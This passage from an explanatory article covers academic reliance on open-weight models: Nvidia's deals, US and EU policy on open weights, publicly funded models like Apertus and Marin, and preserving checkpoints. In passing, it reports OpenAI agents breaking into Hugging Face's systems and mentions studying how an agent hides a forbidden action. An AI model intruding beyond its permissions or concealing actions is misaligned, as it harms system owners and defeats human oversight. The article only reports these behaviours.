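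Nvidia also agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Kress indicated that the purchase was going ahead. If it does, Nvidia will own the main website for downloading open models and the developer of SmolLM, while also publishing Nemotron and paying for half of Ai2's largest project. Switching from Olmo to SmolLM would then do very little to reduce a university group's exposure to Nvidia's decisions.

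### The debate over restrictions

American officials have also considered limiting open-weight models. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (August 2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes how the US government moved from promoting innovation to reacting to security risks. The government required advance notice of new models and used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. It was also considering applying similar scrutiny to Chinese open models, after Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had come close to the best American models.

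The security argument for closed models is that their developers keep control after release. They can monitor users, block some of them or withdraw the model, while the developer of an open model can do none of these things once people have copies. Artzi accepts that the safeguards on closed models aren't foolproof but compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. Regulators would also find it easier to certify a few large companies, and victims would know whom to hold responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face could demand a settlement from OpenAI, but it might have had nobody to ask if an anonymous user had been running a downloaded model.

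The same incident also weakens the argument, because the agents ran on a closed model that its own developer failed to control. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, argues that closed models can also be misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them concentrates the risk.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies published an open letter warning the government against "premature restrictions" on open weights. The letter stressed competitiveness, and the signatories have a clear interest in the issue. But opposing restrictions doesn't commit a company to releasing anything. Microsoft signed a few months after hiring much of the OLMo team, and Meta signed after keeping its newest model closed.

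Landay agrees with the companies' position but thinks they are asking for too little. In his view, publishing only the weights is "open distribution", because outsiders can run the model but can't see how the developer made it. He wants developers to meet the highest level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, called Open Science, which also requires the training code and either the data or a thorough description of it. Without these, researchers can't study, for example, how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions. The experiments on Olmo and Qwen support his view, since researchers could trace Olmo's faults to particular training examples but are still arguing about why random rewards improved Qwen.

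Landay thinks universities should build leading models themselves, because they can work on longer timescales than companies and pursue questions that bring in no revenue. Artzi's question about money is hardest to answer for this proposal. Ai2 had the backing of a large foundation and still concluded that competing at the largest scale was extremely difficult for a nonprofit, and few universities have more computing power than Ai2. Landay's proposal is more realistic for models the size of Olmo than for frontier models, unless governments pay far more than they do now.

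### The legal position and what a restriction would do

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and the award to Ai2 was part of it. In early August 2026, the US government was considering special scrutiny of Chinese open models, but it was still only considering it. In early December 2026, researchers could still download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Nvidia was presenting its new open models as a way to advance American leadership.

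The European Union's AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of the training content, but a summary is much less useful to researchers than searchable data.

The effect on universities would depend on what kind of restriction the US chose.

| Possible restriction | Likely effect on university research |
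|---|---|
| Notice or tests before a release | New models arrive later; existing ones are unaffected |
| No publication of weights above a certain capability | Research on the largest models stops advancing, but work on models like Pythia and Olmo continues |
| No use of Chinese models | Many groups that study reasoning have to replace Qwen |
| No American hosting of Chinese models | Groups with copies can continue, but others struggle to repeat their experiments |

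A limit based on capability would do the least damage to interpretability, because most university groups can't run the largest models. A limit based on country of origin would do more damage, since it would cover Qwen models small enough to run on one processor. It could also affect fully open American models, since Ai2 used answers from Qwen models to train Olmo 3 and would have to find another source for the next version.

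Ai2 argues that without open models, fewer teams could do research and a few companies would set the field's direction. It also notes that American researchers increasingly rely on models from abroad, and recommends a strong domestic supply. Ai2 would benefit if that recommendation were followed, but researchers do depend on foreign models. Until American developers offer small models as capable and convenient as Qwen's, a ban on foreign models would mostly leave researchers with older or weaker ones.

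Officials couldn't delete weights that people had already downloaded, but universities would probably obey a ban on open models because much of their research money comes from the federal government.

### Publicly funded models

Switzerland has gone furthest in paying for a large model with public money. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Its two versions have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the weights, code, intermediate checkpoints and scripts for rebuilding the training data. The wider programme behind Apertus started with about 20 million Swiss francs and 10 million processor-hours on a public supercomputer. At the $2 an hour that Ai2 uses in its estimates, those hours were worth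 about $20 million.

Apertus can't replace Olmo or Pythia for every purpose. Its developers used a training objective that skips some of the tokens in each passage, so the model is less likely to memorise text word for word. This is sensible for a public service, but it makes Apertus an unusual case for anyone studying how ordinary models memorise. Its multilingual data are more of an advantage, because a group studying how a model handles Portuguese can check the Portuguese text in Apertus's training data, which is impossible with Gemma.

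Stanford's Marin is a university-led project with models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. GeekWire lists it among the fully open models that Ai2 compared with Olmo 3. Its team runs experiments in public and publishes the plans, code, data and results, including those from failed runs. Failed runs can be valuable to researchers who study training, because developers seldom release them. Google's programme for academic users provides Marin's processors, so the project has no comparable cash budget for computing and depends on Google continuing to supply them.

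Abu Dhabi is another public funder. Its state-backed university for AI, MBZUAI, led the development of K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters.

These projects make the supply more secure because no single company or foundation can end all of them. But their models are far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 40 times as many parameters as the largest version of Apertus. Public money has so far paid for medium-sized open models, which are enough for a good deal of interpretability research but not for studying what only the strongest models can do.

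### What remains when a supplier stops

A downloaded model keeps working after its developer stops supporting it. Pythia, Olmo and most Qwen models have licences that the developer can't revoke from users who follow the terms. Storage is also cheap, since at two bytes per weight, all 154 checkpoints of the 16 Pythia models take up about 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

If Hugging Face removed a release, researchers would have to rely on copies people had already made. Thousands of users have the final weights of a popular model, but few download every checkpoint or several trillion tokens of training text. The checkpoints and training text are the most useful parts for studying training, and they would be the hardest to find elsewhere.

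Some tools also need someone to run them. OLMoTrace searches Olmo's training data through an index on Ai2's servers. The index lists every position in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, at six bytes each, so the list alone takes up about 35 terabytes. If Ai2 switched the index off, another institution could rebuild it from the published data, but a doctoral student probably couldn't.

Researchers can sometimes extend an old release without its original developer's money. Stability AI, which supplied the computing for Pythia, ran into financial trouble in 2024, but PolyPythias used the published code and data to train new versions with other random seeds, though only for models of up to 410 million parameters. Olmo 3 would be much more expensive to extend, and the people who know the most about training it now work for Microsoft.

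Existing models also become less relevant. Pythia remains good for studying how induction heads form, since that process doesn't change when newer models come out. But a team that wants to know how an AI agent hides a forbidden action needs a model that can do this, and an archive of models from 2023 or 2025 may not contain one.
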